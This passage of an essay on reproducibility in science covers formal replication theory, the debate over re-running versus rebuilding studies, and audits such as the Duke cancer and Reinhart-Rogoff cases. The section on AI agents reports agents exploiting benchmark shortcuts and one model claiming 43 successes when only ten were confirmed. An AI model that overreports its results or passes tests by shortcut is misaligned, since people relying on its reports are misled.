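In the same 2018 paper, Baumgaertner and colleagues write that auditability of the methods before data collection "appears to be essential for reproducibility." The apparent contradiction arises mostly because auditability covers several things. A team that doesn't need the data values may still need the other parts. For example, if the psychologist withholds her word list and instructions, another laboratory has to guess what they were.

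Small omissions can matter as well. Suppose the raven researchers caught 12 birds and couldn't classify two of them because they were covered in mud. Eight black ravens could mean 8/10 or 8/12, and a second team has to know which calculation the first one used. To reproduce the margin of error, it also has to know how the birds were sampled. If the researchers sampled ten birds from a huge population, the standard error of an estimate of 0.8 is about 0.13. If they took ten birds from a flock of 20 without putting any back, it is about 0.09. In projects that gave many analysts the same data and question, the analysts also filled such gaps differently.

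The 2023 paper is a little less strict about procedures. Buzbas and colleagues write that disclosing them "seems to be the easiest way" to let others design an equivalent procedure, and the stopwatch example shows that the second procedure can look quite different from the first. But a team that deliberately replaces counting with timing still has to know what the first team was counting.

This brings the theory closer to the precondition view than its main conclusion suggests. Buckheit and Donoho's stories were about forgotten settings and software that its own author could no longer use. In the theory, these are part of the methods, and a replicator needs information about the methods. The remaining disagreement is over whether a replicator also needs the original data values. The theory's conclusion that they aren't needed is partly true by definition, much like the conclusion Donoho and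 colleagues reached by making openness part of the meaning of "reproducible." In the theory, a replication experiment is by definition a study with new data, so it can proceed without the old data. The conclusion is still correct, and it refutes the general claim that data sharing is a prerequisite. But it doesn't show how often seeing the original data would have helped replicators in practice.

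A more serious limit is that Baumgaertner and colleagues assume through most of their analysis that the methods are reliable, which sets aside most of the data-entry and programming errors that audits are meant to catch. Suppose 60 percent of ravens are black, and the researchers saw six black birds in ten but typed eight, so they published a proportion of 0.8. Exact repeats without the typing error would give 0.8 about 12 percent of the time and 0.6 about 25 percent of the time. An auditor who compared the data file with the field notes would correct the published result to 0.6 and roughly double its reproducibility rate.

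This is consistent with both conclusions, since the audit replaced one result with another and didn't change the rate of either. But it is also one of the main ways advocates expect audits to help. Buzbas and colleagues list recording errors, faulty measurements and wrong models among the things that can raise or lower the rate. They don't estimate how common such errors are or how much auditing would reduce them, and a theory of this kind can't supply those numbers. It also remains unclear, according to *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (2026), whether the problems behind failed re-runs shift reported effects in a particular direction or behave more like random measurement error.

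### Measuring the distance between two studies

In their 2024 paper, Buzbas and Devezer try to measure how much each difference between an original study and its replication matters. They swap the parts of the two studies in every possible combination and calculate the reproducibility rate of each hybrid. The *replication distance* for a part is the absolute difference between the average rate with the original's version of that part and the average rate with the replication's version.

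The example uses simulated data on dugongs, large marine mammals. Two studies predict whether a 17-year-old dugong weighing 250 kilograms is long enough to be certain to breed. The first uses age and weight as predictors, a linear model, a conventional analysis, and inaccurate ages and weights for only 20 animals. The second uses age alone, a curved growth model, a Bayesian analysis, and accurate measurements of 100 animals. Combining these four choices in every possible way gives 16 studies, and a study succeeds if its prediction matches the true answer.

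The distances were 0.539 for the model, 0.406 for the methods before data collection, 0.110 for the data and 0.036 for the analysis. These figures are weak grounds for replicators to worry more about models and procedures than about data, because four of the 16 hybrids are impossible. Those four need weights that no one recorded, and Buzbas and Devezer count each as having a rate of zero. If one compares only pairs of studies that someone could run, the distance for the methods before data collection falls almost to zero, and the distance for the model falls to about 0.13.

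The small distance for the data is also an average that hides a large effect. With the linear model, the 100 accurate records gave the right answer 99 percent of the time, and the 20 distorted ones only 64 percent. The curved model did much better with poor data. An audit might catch distorted records, so this result should be weighed against the assumption of reliable methods. But the example changes both the sample size and the accuracy of the records, so it can't show how much correcting the records alone would help.

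Buzbas and Devezer leave background knowledge out of the measure because they don't know how to calculate with it, and they say the method is not yet ready for practitioners. They would also rather researchers didn't attempt loose copies of complicated studies. Their *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* argues that most replication results are hard to interpret because flaws in the original, flaws in the replication and differences between the two studies could all be responsible. It proposes instead changing a study one part at a time until only the conditions needed to produce the result remain, and then replicating that simpler study.

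Buzbas and Devezer argue in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) that even the reproducibility rate becomes harder to interpret when replications aren't exact. In one field, every result might recur half the time, while in another, half the results might always recur and the rest never. If researchers replicate each result once and record only success or failure, both fields will show a rate of about 50 percent. Replicating more results once each won't distinguish them. SCORE has this limitation too, since it mostly replicated each result once.

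Buzbas and Devezer also calculate that 100 non-exact replications might carry only as much information about the average rate as nine exact ones. This assumes that all 100 share a single rate that was itself drawn at random, and that the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, a value they chose for illustration. They acknowledge that real projects look more like separate studies, each with its own rate. In that case, 100 replications count as 100 for estimating the average. Large projects can therefore estimate how often results recur across a group of studies, although one verdict per study is little evidence about any particular result.

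### The authors' replies

Buzbas and colleagues expect practicing scientists to be disappointed that the theory has no immediate use. They answer that real science is too "messy, ambiguous, loose" to analyze directly, and that theoretical work requires idealization. They don't oppose data sharing, which allows audits and further research, but they want people to judge it by those benefits and its ethical drawbacks instead of treating it as a step toward reproducible results.

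Devezer was blunter in an interview, *Q&A with Berna Devezer* (2026), calling openness a virtue but "not a standard." She said each field should decide what to require and who bears the burden. She also complained that most critics attack the implications of her group's conclusions instead of engaging with the models, and said that pushing back won't change what the group found.

This defense of the mathematics is fair, and none of the objections above overturns it. But the group also draws practical implications, which critics are entitled to question. The 2023 paper concludes that neither eliminating malpractice nor encouraging replication would "necessarily" improve reproducibility. That is true, but it leaves open whether such reforms would usually improve it.

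## The view that a study should be rebuilt, not re-run

In the raven example, a second researcher could reach the same estimate with a different stopping rule, or even with a stopwatch. Chris Drummond, the machine-learning researcher who swapped the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability," thought such differences made a second study worth doing. In *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009), he opposed a growing campaign to have authors submit code and data with every paper. He argued that running someone's program again shows little except that they did what they said, and that researchers learn more by reaching the same result in another way.

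### What a different experiment adds

Drummond's main example is the old dispute over whether light travels at a finite speed. In the 1670s, Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He thought this was because the distance the light had to travel changed. Many astronomers preferred explanations that involved Jupiter's orbit. Most of them changed their minds only after 1729, when James Bradley found a small shift in the apparent positions of stars. A finite speed of light also explained this shift, which was unrelated to Jupiter.

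Astronomers could have timed Io for fifty more years without settling this, because both explanations predicted the same eclipses. Drummond concluded that "one should replicate the result not the experiment," because agreement between two experiments supports the result more strongly the more the experiments differ.

Suppose a colleague thinks the walkers' two extra words in the memory study are equally likely to have come from the walk or from the quieter room they came back to. Re-running the original script would leave her at 50 percent for each explanation. So would finding a gain in another laboratory that copied the quiet room, because she would expect one under either explanation. If the laboratory instead tested everyone in the same room, she would expect a gain 80 percent of the time if walking helps and 10 percent of the time if only the room mattered. Finding one would then raise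 her confidence in walking to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 percent.

This leaves out a third explanation, that the first gap was a fluke. A laboratory can test for that by recruiting new students and copying everything else. Drummond allowed for this in a later paper, *Reproducible research: a minority opinion* (2017), which distinguished three kinds of check. Researchers can duplicate an experiment as closely as possible, flaws included. They can repeat it with a new sample from the same source, to guard against chance. Or they can change it on purpose to see whether the result survives, which he called "retestability." He thought only retestability deserved to be called a gold standard, and that duplication was too weak to be even a minimum standard.

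Large changes to an experiment make a success more convincing, but they also make a failure even harder to interpret. A close copy is therefore often the better choice for someone who doubts the original. The speed of light example doesn't show the problem of interpreting a failure, because Bradley's evidence agreed with Rømer's.

### The replies to Drummond

In July 2009, Drummond posted a short version of his argument on a forum for open-source machine-learning software. Soeren Sonnenburg, lead author of a 2007 paper that Drummond had singled out for criticism, replied that he often struggled to get published results again and would be happy if shared code achieved only that. Tom Fawcett asked what an experiment in machine learning was and requested an example.

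Drummond illustrated his view with the idea that a program learning to sort examples into categories can do better if it also sees unlabeled ones. He said that repeating an early experiment exactly would add no support for this idea, while an experiment with different software, data, settings and machines would add a lot. His argument works well for such a broad claim, which many algorithms could confirm. It works less well when a paper claims that one new algorithm beats its rivals, because the code may be the only full description of that algorithm, as in Buckheit and Donoho's stories.

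Roger Peng replied in 2012 to a draft of Drummond's later paper, agreeing with most of its objections but drawing the opposite conclusion. He accepted that re-running analyses had never been essential to science outside mathematics, but still valued it for studies that are too costly to repeat. He also accepted that hardly anyone would read most shared code, but pointed out that the same is probably true of most open-source software, which is still valuable.

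They also agreed that sharing code would do little about misconduct, which creates a difficulty for Drummond. In 2009, he thought the most obvious reason to repeat an experiment exactly was to check for fraud, which he considered too rare to justify the effort. Peng noted that someone committing fraud can easily make the work pass a re-run. If the psychologist had invented her scores, her script would still return two words. Re-running is therefore a poor test for fraud. It is better at catching honest mistakes in reporting, a use that Drummond gave little attention.

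Neuroskeptic (2018), in *Is Reproducibility Really Central to Science?*, conceded that several kinds of evidence together make the best case for a hypothesis, but argued that a hypothesis is "a house built on sand" if none of the findings it rests on would hold up on repetition. This seems right, but it only supports the need for findings that recur when someone repeats the same methods. It doesn't show that anyone needs the original files.

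Drummond's other objections were practical. He expected that reviewers who had to check code would spend less time thinking about the research, and he worried that constant checking would erode trust between scientists. He also doubted that many people would use the code, since many papers get few or no citations. He did not oppose open data or open-source software, which he used himself, but thought that neither needed reproducibility as a justification. He acknowledged that he was relying on intuition, not data, and said that advocates of sharing had done the same.

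### Shared code carries shared errors

In the memory study, writing new code would probably avoid an error that re-running the script would repeat. This is a stronger argument for rebuilding than any Drummond made about fraud. Some hypothetical numbers show how much a second program can add.

Suppose 10 percent of analysis scripts contain an error that changes the main result. If auditors re-run 100 scripts, all 100 may return the published numbers, but about ten of those results will be wrong. Now suppose another programmer rebuilds each analysis from the paper and also gets 10 percent wrong, with errors independent of those in the original scripts. Both programs will be right in about 81 cases and both wrong in about one, where they will usually still give different results. When the two results match, the chance that they are right rises from 90 percent to about 99 percent.

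However, the programs will disagree in about 18 cases, and the rebuilder will have caused half of those disagreements, so people will often need the original code to resolve them. The calculation also assumes that the programmers' errors are unrelated, but both programmers may follow the same wrong or ambiguous description of the method in the paper. Writing the code independently does not help catch errors in the data, because both programs use the same file.

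A common error of this kind in machine learning is *data leakage*. Researchers normally train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. Leakage occurs when the model gets information in training that it would not have in real use, which makes the test too easy. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan drew attention to this in 2023. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, cite their work as evidence that doubts about reproducibility severely affect research that relies on machine learning.

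A hospital team with 1,000 scans, two from each of 500 patients, might set aside 200 at random for testing and use the rest to train a model to detect a disease. About 160 of the test scans will come from patients whose other scan was in the training data. If the model gets all of these right by recognizing the patients, but only 70 percent of the others, its overall score will be 188 out of 200, or 94 percent, while a doctor who uses it on new patients will get 70 percent.

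Anyone who re-runs the team's code will also get 94 percent. Someone who reads the code may notice that it shuffles scans instead of patients. If someone rebuilds the study, her result depends on how the paper describes the split. If the paper mentions only that the team held out a fifth of the data, she might split the data by patient and get 70 percent, which would reveal the problem. If the paper specifies a random fifth of the scans, she will probably reproduce the leak.

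New data may not expose the error either. Another hospital could collect 1,000 scans from 500 new patients, run the same script from start to finish, and get about 94 percent again. The result would keep replicating although the model was much worse than claimed, as it would for the imaginary researcher who always answers one-half. To expose the error, the second hospital would have to test the original model on its own patients or change how the script divides them. This supports Drummond's preference for changing things, but not his case against sharing code, because the code is the most direct place to look for the leak. He did not expect reviewers to study scripts closely, and treated code mainly as something to run.

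### What happened when researchers tried both

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, spent years writing his own versions of published algorithms, many for a software library, and kept notes. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) used those notes to study what makes a paper possible to rebuild. He had tried to implement 255 papers dating from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and had succeeded with 162 (63.5 percent).

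A paper counted as a success if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. If a paper reported a 700-fold speedup and he found a 300-fold one, he accepted it as the same order of magnitude. When a paper compared several methods, at least 90 percent of the new method's rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10 percent of the original.

Raff then compared the outcomes with 26 features of the papers. Code release had no statistically significant relationship with success. He rebuilt 92 of the 136 papers with released code (68 percent) and 70 of the 119 without it (59 percent). His main table gives a p-value of 0.213, while the counts in his appendix give 0.184. Neither value shows that code makes no difference, since a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 3 percentage points in favor of papers without code to 21 points in favor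 of papers with it.

The way Raff chose papers could also have affected this gap. He excluded any paper whose code he had looked at before reproducing its results. That could happen only to papers with released code, and he was probably most tempted to look when he was stuck. The rule may therefore have removed some likely failures from the group with code and inflated its success rate.

Other features mattered much more. Raff succeeded with 72 percent of the papers that stated their hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training a model) or explained how they were picked, and with 38 percent of those that did neither. He also wrote to authors about 50 papers, and rebuilt 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may have supplied missing details or tacit knowledge, though Raff also suggests getting an answer may have made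 him try harder.

Raff measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a mostly complete program, and it had the strongest relationship with whether he could rebuild the work. He rebuilt all 45 papers that he needed to read only once, but only 14 of the 75 that took six or more readings. The relationship is partly circular, since a paper that is hard to implement will need more readings.

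These results also come from one person, who chose papers that interested him and knew some topics much better than others. He could learn about some of the well-known algorithms from lecture notes. He did not record why attempts failed, but he recalled unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings, and he rarely suspected that the published results were false. His failures are therefore better evidence about how well researchers describe their methods than about how often their results are wrong.

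Gundersen and colleagues set out to reproduce the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, using the original code when they could get it. They dropped eight of the 30 papers because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with code and data (86 percent), and five of the 15 that came with data only (33 percent).

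With so few papers, this difference could be due to chance. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence is stronger if only full successes count. The team had five among the seven papers with code and one among the 15 without it, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. But a full success meant only that every experiment the team *completed* had matched. For one of the six papers in the 86 percent, the team completed one of ten experiments.

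The time limit probably explains much of the gap. Gundersen's team reached the 40-hour limit on 12 papers, ten of which had no shared code. Raff, who had no such limit, once succeeded after working on a paper on and off for four and a half years. A more patient rebuilder might also have reproduced some of the papers that Gundersen's team could not. Researchers who share code may also write clearer papers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing code.

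The quality of the code's documentation made little difference to Gundersen's team, as long as they could read the code. Problems with the data mattered more. The team could not reproduce the results of any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one in the paper, or of any of the four that did not explain how the data were split for training and testing.

Code release seems not to matter in one study and to matter a great deal in the other because the two studies asked different questions. Raff never opened the code, so it could not help him directly. His comparison tests whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to rebuild from, and if they do, the effect is modest. Gundersen and colleagues measured how much having the code helps, and it helps a lot if the work has to be done in a week. Both findings fit Drummond's view that getting a result by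 running the original program is a different achievement from getting it without that program.

Neither study was designed to test results on new data. Gundersen and colleagues used the original datasets and dropped papers that would have required them to collect their own. Raff does not state which data he used. He rebuilt 24 of the 41 papers that used no public dataset, so he may have tested some of those methods on other data. That would come closer to a replication experiment, but he did not report these cases separately.

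### AI systems that re-run and rebuild studies

Raff and Gundersen's team did this work by hand. By 2026, researchers could give much of it to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and respond to errors. CORE-Bench (2024) tests whether agents can re-run published analyses. In its hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 33 percent of these tasks and GPT-5 27 percent.

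Those scores were soon out of date. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent completed all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the test, and several others missed only one. Agents did about as well on new tasks from physics, engineering and economics. The software around the model matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 completed 95 percent of the tasks with one set of tools and 51 percent with another.

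The team had to correct the test because 20 of the original tasks contained shortcuts. In some, an agent could find the answer in old output files without running the analysis. A folder that already contains the published figures could fool a human auditor in the same way. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code was known to run, so its scores measure the agents' performance and do not show how much of the literature would pass an audit.

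Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized trial in which people re-ran 20 machine-learning and social-science papers with or without an agent's help. Agents cut the time by more than half. The true time saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

Rebuilding a study is harder than re-running it, at least for new machine-learning methods. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing one main result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. For each group of papers, the best agent succeeded with 41 percent of those that came with code, data and trained models, 27 percent of those that lacked the trained model, and 15 percent of those that lacked code. Gundersen and colleagues found the same pattern with fewer papers. Again, papers without code may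 differ in other ways.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the figures don't measure what the strongest systems can do. No human tried the same papers. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the published number, which could be due to the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper.

Agents have done better with social science, where the analyses are usually more standard. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 economics and political science papers, but not the code or the results. Human checkers had already re-run all 48 successfully. Of the estimates the three best agents produced, 85 to 91 percent had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 percent of the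 time.

For the best agent, more than 80 percent of estimates fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original estimates, using the original standard errors. This is a lenient test, because a standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Here the sample was the same, so a perfect rebuild should match almost exactly. Only about a fifth of papers got the top grade, which roughly means their numbers were within 2 percent of the originals.

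Kohler and colleagues traced the largest share of the discrepancies to the papers themselves. One paper did not explain which code in the data stood for Democrats. One agent correctly guessed 200, while another guessed 100. The original script would have immediately shown the correct code. But a language model made most of these diagnoses, and when people checked 49 of them, they confirmed only 33.

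The largest effort so far was a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML, another major AI conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers, and that 12 percent (266) passed in full. In 23 percent, at least one claim was contested or appeared false. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

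These developments weaken Drummond's argument about the burden on reviewers, since an attempt in *RECLAIM* cost about $12 on average. Authors still have to assemble their files, but they may not have to polish them, because CORE-Bench agents worked without step-by-step instructions. Someone still has to check the agents. One model in *RECLAIM* reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only ten. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, agents passed 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that its automated auditor for social science can miss small code errors and minor mismatches between a paper and its code.

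Cheap agents also reduce the need to choose between re-running and rebuilding. In the hospital example, one agent could re-run the script and get 94 percent while another rebuilt the analysis and got 70 percent. Someone could then compare the two programs and find the line that shuffles scans. This works only if the authors have shared both code and data, so cheap rebuilding is a reason for more openness. Salunkhe and colleagues found seven papers whose released files gave a different setting from the one in the text, the kind of mismatch such a comparison could catch.

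Two agents may not be independent, though. They may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way if they use the same underlying model, and the study's original code could have been in either agent's training data. The 99 percent in the earlier calculation would then be too high. Agents can also be inconsistent. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same agent on the same paper more than once, 25 to 32 percent of the matched estimates differed by more than 1.96 standard errors.

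Drummond most wanted a different experiment, and none of this provides one. In machine learning, an agent could often do so by trying a method on another public dataset. Kohler and colleagues also mention ReplicatorBench, a project in which agents look for new data to test a social-science hypothesis. But for the memory study, someone still has to recruit 80 students and have half of them take a walk.

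### Models that outsiders cannot keep

Some studies depend on a *hosted model*, an AI system that runs on a company's computers and answers requests over the internet. The company can change or withdraw the model, and researchers usually can't save a copy. Gundersen and colleagues worried about experiments on large language models with closed code and training data, because outsiders might never find out what caused an effect.

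Suppose the psychologist has her students write essays after their walk and uses a hosted model to grade them. A year later, the company that hosts the model retires it. If she saved the grades, a colleague can still audit everything she did with them, but nobody can rerun the grading to check it, and another laboratory can't repeat her exact procedure on new essays. Publishing her instructions to the model, her script and every essay wouldn't change this, because part of her method, in the terms of the formal theory, has disappeared.

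How much this matters depends on the claim. If she claims that walking improves writing, another laboratory can test that with a different model or human graders, and Drummond would find matching results more convincing than an exact repeat. If her claim is about the model itself, for example that it favors long essays, a different model can't test it. Unless someone repeated the test before the company withdrew the model, the saved grades will remain the only evidence.

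Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that relied on paid or closed services, so their success rates don't cover such studies. Their own project also depends on hosted models. Three of their four agents used models that anyone can download and keep, but they accessed the fourth agent's model through Meta's service and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to grade every attempt. They published the records of the attempts so that others can repeat the grading. If Anthropic retires Sonnet 5, anyone repeating it will have to use a different model or grade the records by hand, as three people did for the original study.

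## The view that openness serves scrutiny, whether or not a study can be repeated

When a company retires a hosted model, a study's saved records may be all that anyone can still check. Many researchers have always been in this position. Archaeologists destroy a layer of soil by digging through it, and economists can't rerun the years after the Second World War. Some philosophers and methodologists think people should judge openness by the errors and misconduct it exposes, not by how often results replicate. They can accept the formal argument that posting a study's files doesn't change its reproducibility rate, and still value the files because they let other people find out what went wrong.

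### Research that nobody can repeat

Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, argues that getting the same result with the same methods is a sensible standard for only some kinds of research. She distinguishes six kinds, mainly by how much control researchers have over the conditions of their studies.

| Type of research | Control over conditions | What "reproducible" means |
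|---|---|---|
| Software development | Total | The same data give the same results |
| Standardized experiments, such as clinical trials | Very high | Running the experiment again gives the same results |
| Semi-standardized experiments, such as psychology or work with laboratory mice | Limited | Different experiments agree, a prediction based on earlier findings holds, or differing results reveal which conditions matter |
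| Non-standard experiments and research on rare or perishable materials | Low | Any skilled researcher with the same methods and materials would get similar results |
| Case descriptions, such as medical case reports | None | Any skilled observer would pick out similar patterns |
| Participant observation, as in anthropology | None | Researchers expect different observers to produce different data |

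The memory study is a semi-standardized experiment that another laboratory can repeat. For rare materials and case descriptions, the standard is what another expert *would* have found at the same time and place, and often nobody can go back and check.

Leonelli thinks researchers in these fields make up for this by documenting their work more carefully. Anthropologists, for example, report their circumstances and commitments so that readers can judge how these affected what the anthropologists noticed. Researchers can also compare evidence from different sources, which she calls triangulation. In February 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union each recorded a burst of neutrinos from the same exploding star. Physicists can compare the three recordings even though the explosion can't be repeated.

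*The Reproducibility of Research in Flanders* (Leonelli and Lewandowsky 2022), a report for the Flemish academy of sciences, gives the example of an ethnographer who studies how people on a Polynesian island rebuild after a flood. Another ethnographer who arrives ten years later could not repeat the study, because the island will have changed. But if the first ethnographer kept the records and is willing to show them, a colleague could read the dated field notes, check quotations against the recordings, and see whether aerial photographs fit the account.

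Guttinger (2020), in *The limits of replicability*, calls this line of thought the "new localism." On this view, a field in which 80 percent of direct replications fail might be working normally, because the standard of replication may never have applied to it. Researchers whose results don't hold up could use this view to excuse them, so it matters where the exemption ends, and Guttinger acknowledges that nobody has settled this. Several writers exempt research on living things, which change with experience. But some researchers who work with mice have kept the ideal of replication and instead vary the animals' strain and housing, so that a result depends less on any one condition. Simulations suggested that spreading an experiment over several laboratories could raise reproducibility from 50 to 80 percent.

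Guttinger therefore recommends deciding case by case, and wants philosophers to study the other "trust-establishing practices" that scientists rely on. Leonelli and Lewandowsky also warn against defining reproducibility too loosely, because researchers could then excuse a failed replication by switching to a different method. The psychologist with the memory study couldn't reasonably claim an exemption, since recruiting another 80 students isn't hard.

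Opening records to scrutiny can also hurt people. The Belfast Project recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from both sides of the conflict in Northern Ireland and promised to keep them confidential until the speakers died. Leonelli and Lewandowsky recount that the Northern Irish police obtained the tapes through American courts, and that this ended plans for another oral history. The tobacco industry took over the funding of a long-running heart disease study to control its data. The industry then reanalysed the data and attributed smokers' higher risk to "constitutional factors" such as ethnicity.

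These cases are reasons to be careful about who gets access, but they don't rule out audits. The team that re-examined the American air pollution studies checked confidential records without publishing them.

### Re-running the numbers and inspecting the data

An audit can be a *re-run*, which checks that the published numbers follow from the data, or a *forensic inspection*, which checks whether the data could be genuine. Fabricated data can easily pass a re-run, as Peng pointed out. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *It's not only peer-reviewed, it's reproducible!* (2013) proposes reproducibility as a mark of quality like peer review, but concedes that authors could still manipulate their data.

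Suppose the psychologist invented her walkers' scores by copying the sitters' and adding two. Someone reading the columns might notice that twelve walkers in a row each had exactly two words more than the sitter in the same position. If two unrelated scores differ by exactly two about one time in eight, twelve such differences in a row would happen by chance about once in 69 billion tries.

The inspector would still have to rule out an accident, such as a formula pasted into the wrong column. Inspectors also look for many patterns at once, so they will sometimes find a less extreme one by chance. A forensic inspection can show that data are wrong, but it often can't show who is responsible. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the data are real, because a careful forger may leave no pattern.

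Re-running an analysis and inspecting the data also require different files. Someone re-running the analysis needs the final dataset and preferably the code. An inspector needs a record for each person, preferably in the original spreadsheet rather than a tidy export, because formatting and formulas can contain clues.

The philosopher Peels lists fraud, questionable research practices, human error and changed conditions among the reasons a replication can fail. An audit can sometimes distinguish between these causes.

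### Reversed labels in the Duke cancer studies

Potti and colleagues' chemotherapy research at Duke University shows how much auditors can recover from incomplete files. The Duke team started with a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, looked for genes whose activity differed between the two groups, and used those genes to predict whether a patient's tumor would respond.

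For *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), Baggerly and Coombes had public data on the cell lines, and the software, gene lists and some processed data that the Duke team had posted. They had no script connecting these to the published results, so they had to work out the steps themselves.

Baggerly and Coombes began with doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug. The Duke team had tested its predictions on samples from 122 leukemia patients and listed 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The public source listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. The Duke file didn't name its cell lines, so Baggerly and Coombes compared its 8,958 rows of numbers with the public data until every row matched. One of the lines labeled "sensitive" was named for its resistance to doxorubicin.

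They then compared the patient samples with each other and found that only 84 of the 122 were distinct. One appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. After the journal published a correction, the Duke team posted a new list of 95 samples, but only 80 of these were distinct, and six were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

For another drug, cisplatin, the published genes did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones. When Baggerly and Coombes moved every gene down one row in the table, they got a clear separation and eventually an exact match with the published figure. The shift accounted for 41 of the 45 genes. The Duke team had singled out the other four as a biological reason to believe the result, but the chips used in the experiment did not measure two of them.

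The labels for pemetrexed were also reversed, and a clinical trial was using these predictions to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin for lung cancer patients. If the method had worked, the reversed labels could have led to patients getting the wrong drug. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the procedure without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

If another hospital had tried the method on new patients and failed, the Duke team could have blamed differences in the patients or the laboratory work. They had already answered an earlier critique by saying that the critics got the same results when they used the Duke methods. The method had also appeared to work on new patients in a study of a European breast cancer trial, which reported a score of 0.943 for its best predictions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 from the same patients'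 data. It would have been hard for a failed replication to outweigh that published success, but the audit gave people specific rows and labels to check.

Finding the errors did not stop the trials right away. According to The Cancer Letter's *Duke Scandal Timeline*, Duke suspended enrollment in late 2009 and asked outside reviewers to examine the methods. Baggerly sent the university a report on further problems, but Duke withheld it from the reviewers at the request of Potti's mentor, Joseph Nevins. The reviewers called the predictors "scientifically valid," and Duke restarted the trials. The Cancer Letter's *Duke Scandal* reports that a medical student in Potti's laboratory had already warned the university about problems there in 2008.

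Baggerly and Coombes described simple mistakes and did not allege fraud. *Anil Potti*, an online encyclopedia entry, reports that Nevins said in 2012 that someone had manipulated the data, and that a federal investigation confirmed this in 2015. The public files were enough to show the results were wrong, but an official inquiry was needed to establish misconduct.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows

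In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth drops sharply once a country's public debt exceeds 90 percent of its annual output. In 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, they found average growth of about 3 to 4 percent a year below that threshold and −0.1 percent above it. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the work to argue for cutting public debt.

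Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data, but not the exact series, years and methods they used in the paper. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the published averages from the posted files. In the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his professor Robert Pollin recalls that he assumed Herndon must be wrong and took about a month to be convinced. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet.

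*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that the averaging formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet stopped five rows too early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded the early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without explaining why, and they had given each country equal weight, however many years it had high debt. The exclusions left New Zealand with only one high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years, when growth averaged 2.4 percent.

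With the spreadsheet, Herndon and colleagues could calculate the effect of each problem separately:

| Calculation | Average growth above 90 percent debt |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Missing rows only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal weight for each country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
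| All three, plus a small copying error | −0.1% |

The missing rows were an embarrassing mistake, but on their own they lowered the average by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from combining the exclusions with the weighting, which gave New Zealand's one bad year so much influence. The weighting is a matter of judgment and not clearly an error, and Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 consecutive years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere. But Reinhart and Rogoff's own weighting gives 1.9 percent once all the data are restored, so the correction doesn't depend much on which weighting is right.

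Economists cannot rerun the postwar decades. They could look at later years or other countries, but a different pattern there might only mean that the economy had changed. Herndon's early attempts were similarly inconclusive because, while he had only the posted data, a mistake of his own was at least as plausible as a mistake by two famous economists.

### Invented mileages

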